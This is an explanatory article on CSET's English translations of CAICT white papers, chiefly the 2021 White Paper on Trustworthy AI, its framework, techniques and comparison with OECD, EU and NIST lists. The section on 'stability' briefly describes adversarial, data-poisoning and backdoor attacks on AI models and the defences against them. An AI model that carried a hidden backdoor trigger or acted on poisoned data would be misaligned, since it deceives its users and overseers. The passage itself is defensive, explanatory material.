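# CSET's English translations of CAICT white papers on artificial intelligence, including the 2021 White Paper on Trustworthy AI

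## CAICT, CSET and the white papers that were translated

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute and think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It publishes long research reports, many of them titled "white paper", on subjects from 5G networks to artificial intelligence (AI). Most exist only in Chinese. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation founded in 2019 at Georgetown University in Washington, has translated a few into English and posted them online. Three of these translations deal with AI in general or with its basic tools. CAICT wrote the earliest, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), with JD Explore Academy, a research institute of the e-commerce company JD. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* surveys the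 field, and its *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* covers the programming toolkits engineers use to build and train AI models.

A CAICT white paper is a research report with non-binding recommendations, whereas a white paper from the British government or China's State Council sets out official policy. How much a CAICT paper reveals about Chinese officials' thinking is less clear and depends on what kind of body CAICT is.

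### CAICT and its ministry

The *Knowledge Base* (2018) of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, describes CAICT as subordinate to MIIT. CAICT was formerly called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research (CATR), and people in the industry still sometimes used that name in 2018. Much of CAICT's work is in telecommunications. In China's 5G trials, it was a key technical certifier within the IMT-2020 Promotion Group, which MIIT set up with two other government departments. The trials certified that equipment met performance and other technical standards, and their third phase ended in mid-2018.

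CAICT's experts also contributed to China's Cybersecurity Law. They help write the related standards through working groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards, and CAICT is one of the outside technical organisations certified to take part in security reviews of network products under the law. It also helps oversee industry alliances on MIIT's behalf and runs a research centre on internet law. Few Western think tanks do this kind of work, and the label "think tank", which CSET and most other English sources use, describes only part of what CAICT does.

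CAICT combined the same roles in its work on AI. In April 2021, three months before the trustworthy AI paper came out, it opened a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and called on Chinese companies to submit their products for testing. Matt Sheehan, who reported this in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), found the programme more revealing than the paper's remarks on testing.

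The institute also provides figures on the AI industry. In December 2025 the state news agency Xinhua cited CAICT's estimate that China's core AI industry would exceed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) that year, and still described CAICT as a research institute under MIIT (*China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025*, China Daily, 2025).

### How CSET presents a translation

CSET studies AI, biotechnology and how they affect national security. Its publication list, *Reports*, includes translations alongside research papers, data graphics and testimony to American official bodies. The translations follow a fixed layout, as in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)*, a report on the country's data centres, servers and chips. CSET begins with a short summary. It then gives the title in both languages, identifies the author and the ministry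 above it, and links to the Chinese original and an archived copy. Next, it lists an exchange rate, the translation date, the translator (Etcetera Language Group, an outside firm) and the editor (Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager). CAICT's text follows, including the copyright notice, in which CAICT requires credit for any excerpt and threatens legal action against offenders.

The translators put the Chinese term in brackets after many translated terms and add footnotes where a literal translation would confuse foreign readers. In one note, they define "large-scale enterprises" as companies with at least 20 million yuan in annual operating income. In another, they explain the "East-West Compute Transfer" (literally "eastern data, western compute"), a scheme under which China puts new computing capacity in its western regions, because land and power cost less there, to support data centres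 on the crowded east coast. The bracketed terms let a reader with some Chinese check a doubtful word against the original, even if CAICT takes its file offline. CSET used the same firm, editor and pair of links in July 2026, when it translated the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

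The summaries need more care than the rest, because CSET wrote them and sometimes passes judgement in them. The summary of the trustworthy AI paper is neutral and covers only the paper's recommendations. CSET is more critical of CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), which is about large AI models in government offices, in China and abroad. CAICT's preface presents the models as a way to modernise public services. CSET grants in its summary that they could improve those services, but points to local governments' focus on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early, and concludes that the models seem to be strengthening China's "surveillance state". It raised similar concerns in 2020 about CAICT's *Example Applications of Digital Health Technology for Epidemic Prevention and Control* (2020). CSET considered most of the examples benign, such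 as robots that bring meals to hospital staff, but said that others, among them video surveillance that can identify people by their posture, raised "troubling questions about privacy and human rights". These readings may well be fair, but they are those of an American research centre, and anyone who quotes the summary at the top of the page as CAICT's view is misattributing it.

CSET's label for CAICT also varies. CSET called the institute "a PRC state think tank" when introducing the trustworthy AI paper, "a Chinese think tank" for the 2022 survey, "a Chinese state-affiliated think tank" for the framework paper, and "a Chinese state-run think tank" for the computing power paper. CAICT remained under MIIT throughout, so the changes probably reflect house style rather than anything about CAICT.

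### What exists in English

In a guide to its translations, CSET (2023) listed the seven Chinese white papers on the AI industry that it considered most noteworthy as of 29 November 2023, all of which it had translated in full. Three are the CAICT papers on trustworthy AI, AI in 2022 and AI frameworks. Three more come from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is also a think tank under MIIT, and the last comes from Qianzhan, a private market research firm. CSET offers the set as an insight into Chinese expert views of the industry, but six of the seven papers present the views of experts who work for MIIT institutes.

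Three is the right count for that guide, but CSET has translated at least four other CAICT documents, for a total of at least seven. Two of the four already existed when CSET drew up the guide: the epidemic report, of which CSET translated only the part on AI, and CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), the first in that annual series. The second computing power paper and the report on large models in government followed in 2024.

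| Subject of the CAICT document | Chinese publication | English translation | In CSET's 2023 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital health in the COVID-19 epidemic (excerpt) | 24 March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | No |
| Trustworthy AI | 9 July 2021 | 25 August 2021 | Yes |
| Computing power, first edition | 18 September 2021 | 10 November 2021 | No |
| AI framework development | 26 February 2022 | 6 June 2023 | Yes |
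| AI in 2022 | 12 April 2022 | 16 May or 6 June 2022 | Yes |
| Computing power, second edition | 5 November 2022 | 13 May 2024 | No |
| Large AI models in government | 2023 | About June 2024 | No |

The 2022 survey has two dates because CSET's records differ. CSET's guide dates the translation to 6 June 2022, but the translation's page converts currency at the 16 May rate. In both computing power papers, the exchange rate and the translation have the same date, and for the trustworthy AI paper, the exchange-rate date matches the guide. If CSET followed the same practice here, the translators finished on 16 May and the text probably went online on 6 June. This fits with CSET announcing the translation in its newsletter in mid-June.

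The translation delays varied widely. The trustworthy AI paper took 47 days to appear in English, and the other translations of 2020 to 2022 took about as long or less. The framework paper took more than fifteen months, and the second computing power paper took eighteen. The framework paper's translation appeared in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, but the paper described the industry as it was before that release.

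CSET's seven translations are a small sample of CAICT's output. *Collection of 2023 white papers*, a page on the institute's English-language site, lists 22 reports from that year under English titles, with a note that the papers themselves are still in Chinese. Their subjects include broadband, blockchains, quantum information, brain-computer interfaces, consumer protection and the economies of China's counties. None has "artificial intelligence" in its title, and none is among the seven CSET translated. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the 2023 report on large models in government. A reader who knew CAICT only through CSET's guide could easily take it for an AI institute, but CAICT grew out of telecommunications and AI is one of its many interests.

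CAICT documents also make up a small share of CSET's translations. CSET appears to number its translation files in one series, and its March 2026 translation of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) is number 667. If the series has no large gaps, about one in a hundred CSET translations is of a CAICT document.

Other translators have published some of the remaining white papers in English, mostly as excerpts. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of CAICT's 2018 AI Security White Paper covers the general scheme at the start and the policy suggestions at the end. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has published part of CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*, with the Chinese and English side by side. That paper came out in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and the CSIS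 excerpt describes uses of the technology such as synthetic newsreaders, virtual hosts that sell cosmetics on livestreams after midnight, and software that turns novels into screenplays. CAICT seems worried about national security in the DigiChina excerpt and keen on online shopping in the CSIS one, partly because of which pages were chosen.

The most recent CAICT work in English comes from ChinAI, the newsletter of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding's readers voted for a November 2025 CAICT report on AI safety and security, and he translated the first half in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* later linked to the full translation.

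### What standing a CAICT white paper has

In the trustworthy AI paper, CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend new legislation for others to pass, and in the preface they ask readers for criticism and correction. In the 2026 manufacturing document, by contrast, MIIT and several other state bodies, including the market regulator and the National Data Administration, state in their own names what the government intends to do.

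A paper without legal force can still be good evidence of what a ministry thinks. Sheehan wrote in 2021 that CAICT "often represents the position" of MIIT, and DigiChina treated the white papers as a guide to both bodies' views of a technology. "Often" allows for exceptions, though, and the trustworthy AI paper was co-written with the research institute of JD, a retailer, so a given recommendation in it may owe as much to JD as to the ministry. According to ChinAI, the 2025 safety report has four authors affiliated with CAICT, an AI industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which brings it closer to official opinion than the trustworthy AI paper.

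Even a faithful statement of MIIT's view represents only one ministry. DigiChina saw the white papers partly as an effort by MIIT to claim a role while rival centres of power in the party-state were also setting technical standards and strategy. For example, CAICT, from MIIT's side, reported on large models in government offices in 2023, but the October 2025 guidelines on the same subject came from CAC.

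Two public databases blur these distinctions. One is Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in digital policy around the world. The text of its entry, *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, correctly describes a white paper with background and guidance, published by a think tank of MIIT. But the fields beside that text list the paper as a "design requirement" at national level, the government body as "central government", and the status as "adopted" as of 9 July 2021, the day of publication. A researcher who filters the database for Chinese requirements on AI design will find this paper among them, and nothing in those fields marks it as advice.

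The entry in the policy navigator of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025), went online on 9 July 2025, exactly four years after the Chinese publication, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. It correctly describes the paper as "non-binding" but is less precise about who produced it. It lists MIIT as the responsible organisation, and its overview refers to "a PRC state think tank" without naming CAICT or JD.

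That phrase is CSET's. The entry's description repeats the first sentence of CSET's summary almost word for word, including the opening "The following White Paper", although the entry does not include the paper. The entry's three objectives come from CSET's English version of the preface, which gives them as one long sentence. The OECD's database lists the entry under a Chinese ministry, so a policy analyst who looks up China's position on trustworthy AI there is reading an American translation of a think tank's preface.

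## What the 2021 White Paper on Trustworthy AI says

By 2021, governments, companies and universities had published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI, most of them too general for an engineer to build from. In the white paper's preface, CAICT and JD Explore Academy say industry urgently needs to turn such principles into technologies, products and applications. They call the methods for doing this "trustworthy AI". They credit the computer scientist He Jifeng with introducing the idea in China in November 2017, at the Xiangshan Science Conference, a Chinese series of meetings on new research fields. In June 2019 the Group of Twenty (G20) proposed its own AI principles, which the white paper cites as a sign of global consensus.

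### From five risks to five characteristics

The paper begins with five risks that have reduced public confidence in AI. The first is unsafe algorithms, as in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The second is opacity, which CAICT and JD Explore Academy illustrate with a system that rated teachers in Texas, who could not find out how it calculated their scores. The third is bias, and the example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics said it overestimated the risk from Black defendants. The fourth is unclear liability, because when several firms have contributed to a system that causes harm, it is hard to say which of them should be held responsible. The fifth is misuse of personal data, as with ZAO, a Chinese face-swapping app whose terms in 2019 claimed broad rights over users' photographs. The schools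 and courts in these examples are American, and the one Chinese example is a private company.

The White Paper on Trustworthy AI then sets out a framework of five layers. The ethics and law layer sets the requirements. The characteristics layer restates them as five properties of a system: "reliable and controllable", "transparent and explainable", "data protection", "clear responsibilities", and "diversity and tolerance", which covers fairness. The supporting technologies layer helps engineers build in these properties. The company practice layer covers how a firm manages a system from design to use, and the industry practice layer covers what no firm can do alone, such as agreeing on standards.

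CAICT and JD Explore Academy drew the five characteristics partly from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who read 84 ethics documents from around the world and recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* which principles appeared in each. The white paper combines the five most frequent principles with a pledge and a set of guidelines from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). As Luong and Arnold (2021) explain in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, the Chinese leadership uses such alliances to bring companies together with local governments and universities.

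| Risk | Matching principle (documents out of 84) | Characteristic | Supporting technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe algorithms | Non-maleficence (60) | Reliable and controllable | Stability |
| Opacity | Transparency (73) | Transparent and explainable | Explainability |
| Misuse of data | Privacy (47) | Data protection | Privacy protection |
| Unclear liability | Responsibility (60) | Clear responsibilities | None |
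| Bias | Justice and fairness (68) | Diversity and tolerance | Fairness |

The fourth row has no technology of its own, so responsibility depends on management and law.

The count supports the list less strongly than it seems to, because it measures how often related words appeared, not how much weight the drafters gave them or whether they meant the same thing. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena grouped fairness under justice with diversity, accessibility and even reversibility. They found no principle that all 84 documents shared, only an "emerging convergence" around the top five. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 documents and dignity in 13, but neither is on the list of characteristics. The count also doesn't explain "controllable", which is not among the terms grouped under non-maleficence. The word may have come from AIIA's documents. Xi Jinping is another source, since the preface quotes him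 telling the Politburo in October 2018 to ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable.

### The supporting technologies

The white paper uses "stability" to mean a system's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to make it fail. It describes three kinds of attack. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it. Poisoning corrupts the model's training data. After a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger. Developers can respond by screening their data for anomalies, training the model on altered inputs, or searching a finished model for signs of a backdoor. Three months after the white paper, eight researchers at JD's AI laboratory published *Trustworthy AI*, a technical review that calls the contest between attackers and defenders an arms race (Li, Qi and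 colleagues, 2021). Later attacks easily fooled the first models trained on altered inputs, and newer attacks then defeated an improved version of that defence.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy point to methods that explain a model's decisions after it has been trained. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a much simpler model to the complex model's behaviour in similar cases, to show which features mattered most. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the result. Influence functions identify the training examples that most affected a decision. LIME or influence functions might have helped the Texas teachers somewhat, but none of the three methods guarantees an accurate explanation. Li and colleagues say that small disturbances can change an explanation, that explanations do not always match human interpretation, and that it is difficult to judge whether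 one is faithful to the model.

Privacy takes up two techniques, differential privacy and federated learning. The white paper recommends differential privacy without defining it. The idea is that a published result should look almost the same whether or not any one person's record went into it. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns a result. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results,

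Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε (epsilon) means strong privacy. At ε = 0, the result cannot depend on anyone's record and is useless.

Randomised response, an old survey method, shows how this works. A researcher asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has evaded tax says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" does not prove that someone has evaded tax, but the researcher can still estimate the total. If a share p has evaded tax, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% "yes" answers imply that p is about 30%. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise.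 With 1,000 respondents, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 if everyone had told the truth.

Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Li and colleagues give the example of hospitals that each hold records only of local residents, too few to train a good medical model. In the basic version, training runs as follows:

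1. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each sends back the changes to the model's parameters, and the records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the updated model.
5. The hospitals repeat the cycle until the model stops improving.

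This works when the participants hold the same kind of information about different people. A bank and a shop that hold different information about the same customers need another version, "vertical" federated learning.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy warn that federated learning can leak data even though the records stay at the hospital, because the changes a hospital sends back depend on its records and an attacker may be able to work backwards from them. A hospital can add random noise to its changes, as in differential privacy, but this reduces accuracy somewhat. The group can also use cryptography to compute the average without revealing any single contribution, but this takes a lot of computation and communication.

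To make a model fairer, developers can rebalance the data before training, penalise unequal results during training, or adjust the model's output afterwards. But first they have to decide what "fair" means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that involves heavy lifting, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are strong enough. An employer who hires everyone qualified takes twice as many men as women. If the employer instead hires 30 qualified men and 30 qualified women, half the qualified men are turned away but none of the qualified women are. Li and colleagues call the first standard "separation" (equal chances for equally qualified people) and the second "independence" (equal hiring rates for each group), and note that the two cannot both hold when qualification is correlated with sex.

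It is doubtful that all this was ready for ordinary products. *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, a Chinese survey of ethical principles and governance technology, concludes that federated learning, explainable AI, rigorous safety testing and ethical evaluation were developing fast but were too immature for wide commercial use.

### One system from design to use

In its chapter on company practice, the White Paper on Trustworthy AI covers the stages of an AI system's life. Suppose a bank wants customers to log in by face. Before anyone writes code, the bank reviews whether the purpose is acceptable, what data the system needs and what could go wrong. During research and development, it tests whether the system works for different groups of customers and whether an attacker can fool it. Li and colleagues report that a photograph can deceive a naive face recognition system, that AI-generated video can get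 past the usual check for a live person, and that an attacker can pass as someone else by wearing a small printed patch.

The bank also keeps records of its data, code and settings so it can reproduce a result and find the cause of a failure. It makes sure people can take over from the system, and it builds in what the English translation calls "one-button shutdown", which in this case might switch every customer back to passwords. Once the system is running, the bank tells customers what it does and what its limits are, monitors it for faults, and compensates people it has harmed.

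These duties are sensible, and clearer than a principle such as "AI should be safe". But they cover only procedure, so a bank could carry out every one and still release a poor system, because the list does not set a standard for how well the system must perform. The list also assumes that one company can see the whole process. Li and colleagues pointed out in a May 2022 revision that most firms using a large pre-trained model adapt one that another organisation made, and cannot audit how that organisation made it. Any biases in the original may then pass to the firm's users.

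### Industry measures and recommendations

Some of the work is beyond any single company. CAICT and JD Explore Academy look to industry bodies for common standards, third parties for testing, and insurers for policies that would pay out when AI causes harm. Insurance would help with the liability problem because victims could receive money before a court decides which firm was to blame. But to price the risk, insurers need records of past failures or reliable tests.

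The framework grew out of work already under way, including small-scale testing. In 2020, AIIA assessed 16 AI systems from 11 companies. AIIA is an alliance in which companies take part, so it is not an entirely independent examiner. Li and colleagues note that a company's internal audit can cover the whole life of a system without exposing trade secrets, while an independent audit does more to win public trust.

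The paper closes with recommendations for four groups. The government should speed up AI legislation and regulation. Researchers should study the different requirements of trustworthiness together and look further ahead. Companies should fit their trustworthy AI work to how their business develops, and industry organisations should provide places to exchange experience and cooperate.

In its discussion of research, the White Paper on Trustworthy AI covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. It says that researchers have so far paid too little attention to whether such systems would be trustworthy, and that China should plan research on trustworthy AGI in advance. It does not propose stopping or slowing work on AGI itself, although CSET's summary refers to "taking a cautious approach" to AGI research.

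### Missing thresholds and unresolved conflicts

A tester could not use the framework to pass or fail a product, because CAICT and JD Explore Academy give no thresholds and do not say which measurements should count. For example, a company that sets ε at 20 can truthfully say that it uses differential privacy, but e^20 is about 485 million, so the guarantee is close to worthless. "Fair" is just as open to interpretation, as the hiring example shows.

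The White Paper on Trustworthy AI also acknowledges that its requirements can conflict, but does not say how to trade one off against another. Such conflicts are common. For example, a detailed explanation of a decision may reveal private data, and a full description of an algorithm may help someone attack it.

The JD researchers' review partly fills the first gap. Li and colleagues survey ways to evaluate each aspect of trustworthiness. For robustness, a tester can measure how often attacks succeed or, for some models, prove mathematically that no input change below a certain size will alter the result. For privacy, a tester can check how easily people could be identified in supposedly anonymous data; in one study they cite, 15 demographic attributes were enough to make 99% of participants unique. Explainability is harder to evaluate, and researchers resort to questionnaires or measure how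 well people perform with the system's help. For transparency and accountability, they mostly use checklists. Li and colleagues concede that these three are seldom quantified, which leaves two of the white paper's five characteristics without a usable scale. They also don't recommend general pass marks or a value for ε.

Their one practical rule for handling conflicts between requirements is to give the public, operators and auditors different amounts of information. Otherwise they call for developers to pursue the requirements together, since improving each in isolation may damage the others. They examined these interactions in an experiment on face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Starting with a standard model, they tried all 16 combinations of four added methods, one each for robustness, fairness, explainability and generalisation (here,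 better performance on younger faces). The table gives the results with each model set to wrongly accept only one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people.

| Model | Correct matches accepted, all ages (%) | Under 30 (%) | 30 and over (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 | 66.9 | 83.1 | 31.4 |
| Robustness only | 72.1 | 57.4 | 74.9 | 1.1 |
| Fairness only | 79.8 | 66.7 | 82.3 | 18.8 |
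| Generalisation only | 80.4 | 67.0 | 83.1 | 22.1 |
| Explainability only | 75.7 | 60.7 | 78.6 | 0.6 |
| All four | 79.1 | 64.4 | 82.0 | 1.0 |

The robustness method almost eliminated successful attacks, but the model then rejected many more genuine matches, especially among young people. A different robustness method stopped every attack at this setting but accepted only 14.3% of genuine matches, which would make it useless for unlocking a phone. The fairness method barely helped the group it was meant to help.

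The experiment did not compare the models on equal terms, so the model with all four methods may be a weaker compromise than it looks. Every model with the explainability method started from different pre-training than the rest, which Li and colleagues think explains why the explainability-only model resisted attacks so well. The attacker also prepared its images on the standard model, which gave any model that differed from it an advantage. Li and colleagues warn that their datasets were small and that larger ones might change the results.

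Even with clean data, a tester would not know whether the combined model was fairer than the standard one. With the combined model, the gap in accepted matches between older and younger people grew from 16.2 to 17.6 percentage points. But both scores on the bias index, which the researchers took from a 2020 face-recognition competition, fell slightly, from 1.1 and 0.9 to 1.0 and 0.8, and lower scores are better. Neither the white paper nor the review contains a rule for choosing between the two measures.

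## How the white paper compares with Western frameworks, and what the translation changes

Three Western lists of what makes AI trustworthy closely resemble the one in the white paper. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* contains five principles, which governments adopted in May 2019 and last revised in May 2024. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements in April 2019. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included a list of characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide for organisations that want to limit the harm their AI systems do. The table matches the lists by subject.

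| White paper (2021) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | EU expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety; human agency and oversight | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
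| Data protection | Privacy (part of the human rights principle) | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Clear responsibilities | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Diversity and tolerance | Fairness (part of the human rights principle) | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| No counterpart | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values; inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | None |

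The white paper is closest to NIST's framework, which came out eighteen months later. Both list properties that a company could try to build into a product, and neither has an entry for society at large.

None of the lists is binding in itself. China is not among the 47 adherents to the OECD's principles, but it belongs to the G20, which drew its own 2019 principles from the OECD's. NIST's framework is voluntary, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The EU has gone furthest towards law. Its 2024 AI Act lists the seven requirements in its preamble, and some of the Act's duties already apply. It has banned certain practices, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models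 to document them and publish a summary of their training data.

The white paper has no legal force either, but in January 2026 CAICT still named it as part of the groundwork for a new report on AI safety governance.

### Why the lists look alike

Matt Sheehan noticed the resemblance in a MacroPolo article on 18 August 2021, a week before the date of CSET's translation, and translated the paper's diagram himself. He wrote that the principles were "on face value" very similar to those in other frameworks. They aligned closely with the OECD's and matched a list from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly. Deloitte advises companies, so the match suggests that the white paper was also meant for companies.

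Sheehan thought the white paper's similarity to Western frameworks showed how closely Chinese experts follow the foreign debate. A section headed "The Whole World Attaches Great Importance to Trustworthy AI" reviews White House executive orders, European regulation, and projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation. He concluded that foreigners could influence Chinese policy indirectly by debating surveillance, privacy and safety in their own countries, because Chinese specialists would read the arguments. He did not expect this to stop the worst abuses.

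Many of the 84 ethics documents behind the white paper's five characteristics are American or British, and the paper also cites the G20's version of the OECD principles. A list built from these sources was bound to look like Western lists. The similarity is therefore good evidence of what CAICT read, but much weaker evidence that Chinese and Western experts independently came to want the same things.

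Sheehan also predicted that technical testing would be central to trustworthy AI in China. He compared such tests with ImageNet and SuperGLUE, benchmarks that had sped up research on image recognition and language by giving researchers a score to beat. He thought benchmarks for robustness or explainability might do the same, though he expected the first ones to be crude.

### How much shared words prove

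CSET's researchers have studied the vocabulary of trustworthy AI, though not in Chinese documents. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) searched 2.3 million AI research papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, nearly all from NIST's framework. About 14% of the papers had at least one of the terms in the title or abstract. For each term, the researchers then checked how the 50 most cited papers of 2021 used it.

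Many of the scientists used these terms differently from the policymakers. In nearly two-thirds of the abstracts with "bias", the word was a technical term for part of an algorithm and had nothing to do with discrimination. About a third of the papers on "reliability" were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Probasco and colleagues also found that Amazon's definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" were almost the reverse of NIST's.

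Governments also differ, though less. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) examines ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States, and finds six terms common to all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The white paper covers the same topics. The Canadian documents treat fairness as a matter of procedure, such as an applicant's right to a hearing and to reasons, and are alone in not discussing discrimination under that heading. Every country except Japan expects people affected by a decision to receive an explanation of it. Only the American documents include intellectual property under privacy.

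Toney-Wails and colleagues considered these differences small enough to overcome, but a separate CSET brief on the same five countries warned that they "could substantially affect interoperability and commercial exchanges". Both judgements concern the United States and its close allies. If even the United States and Canada can disagree about what fairness is, the use of the same word in a Chinese paper is little evidence that it means the same thing there.

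Research paper counts also help explain why the white paper lists no supporting technology for "clear responsibilities". Toney-Wails and colleagues found "reliability" in 14,812 AI papers from 2021 and "accountability" in only 276. Most of the highly cited papers on accountability discussed the concept without proposing a way to achieve it.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the direct comparison that the CSET studies lack. They sorted 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from governments and companies, and read each document in its original language. They found strong agreement on reliability and on transparency to users, and moderate agreement on robustness, bias and explainability. On bias, for example, documents from both countries mention ethnicity, sex and religion in connection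 with discrimination, but the Chinese developer Baichuan acknowledged that its model might not account for biases that matter outside China. Agreement on privacy and legal liability was weak, even though all four lists in the table above include privacy and some form of accountability.

The weak result for privacy may partly reflect the choice of documents. Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated on texts specific to AI and acknowledge that they may have missed common ground in laws such as China's Personal Information Protection Law. They also excluded think-tank reports, which ruled out the white paper. They found more interest in privacy-enhancing technologies in the American documents than in the Chinese ones, but the white paper, published by CAICT and JD Explore Academy in 2021, recommends two such technologies and so is closer to the American documents on this point. The American half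 of the sample is also dated, because it relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

Governments could agree fully on a principle and still enforce it differently. Digital Policy Alert, which compared 11 AI rulebooks, including China's, describes the OECD principles as high-level by design. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, that comparison showed real alignment on discrimination and cybersecurity, but the American rules rely on prohibitions where China requires licences for some systems.

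There may be no single Western standard to compare the white paper with. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, argues that "trustworthy AI" has no agreed definition because people bring four different worldviews to it. On that view, more careful drafting would not produce an agreed definition.

### Freedom, control and the state

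The largest gap is in the last row of the table. Under the OECD's second principle, companies and governments that develop or use AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including "freedom, dignity, autonomy of individuals". CAICT and JD Explore Academy dropped freedom, dignity and autonomy when they kept only the five most frequent principles from the 84-document count.

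The cut-off explains the missing liberal values just as well as deliberate removal by a Chinese state institute would. It also excluded beneficence, or doing good, which appeared in 41 documents and is hardly controversial in Beijing. NIST's list does not name freedom or dignity either. However, CAICT and JD Explore Academy did not have to follow the count. They added "controllable", which was not in it, and could have added autonomy in the same way.

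The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a national expert committee issued in September 2021, eleven weeks after the white paper, is a better guide to official Chinese ethics. The first of its six basic requirements is human well-being, which includes respect for human rights. Under "controllable and trustworthy", the committee says that people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave it at any time and stop the system. So "controllable" can include a person's control over the machine, and the norms contain some of what is missing from the white paper.

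The word "controllable" still has a political history. In the 2018 speech cited in the white paper's preface, Xi Jinping linked it to the people's interests and national security. He called again for secure, reliable and controllable AI in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and added fairness, as CAICT noted in a 2024 risk report. The OECD moved towards the idea in 2024, when its member governments revised its safety principle to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The white paper's human takeover and shutdown button would satisfy much of that principle. The two differ more in the purpose of control, because the OECD also presents human oversight as a way to protect individual rights.

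The white paper also addresses companies more than the people their systems affect. The OECD wants anyone harmed by an AI system's output to have enough information to challenge it. CAICT and JD Explore Academy call for user feedback and compensation. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a set of English slides by CAICT's Wang (2023) for a United Nations trade body, adds complaint channels and the user's "right to decide" for recommendation algorithms. These measures go well beyond engineering, but feedback and complaints are weaker than a right to contest a decision, which the Texas teachers in the white paper's own example needed.

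The White Paper on Trustworthy AI, by CAICT and JD Explore Academy, says little about limits on the state's use of AI. NIST's framework is also voluntary and addressed to organisations in general, and Western governments mostly put limits on themselves in other documents. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes a senior official responsible for each system a department uses, and the EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by the police. These are better compared with Chinese rules for officials, such as the internet regulator's 2025 guidelines on large models in government. Because the white paper is written for industry, its lack of detail on such limits is weak evidence of whether the Chinese state accepts them.

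### Where the English misleads

Some odd wording in the translation is harmless, such as "confrontational attack", a literal rendering of the Chinese for "adversarial attack" that anyone who knows the subject will recognise. CAICT's own English is stranger. In Wang's slides, researchers use "confrontation" glasses to unlock 19 phones, federated learning becomes "Federal Learning", and "transparent and explainable" becomes "Transparent and releasable". The last error probably came from the Chinese character 释, which occurs in the words for both "explain" and "release". Such errors would spoil a keyword search like CSET's, but they do not change the argument.

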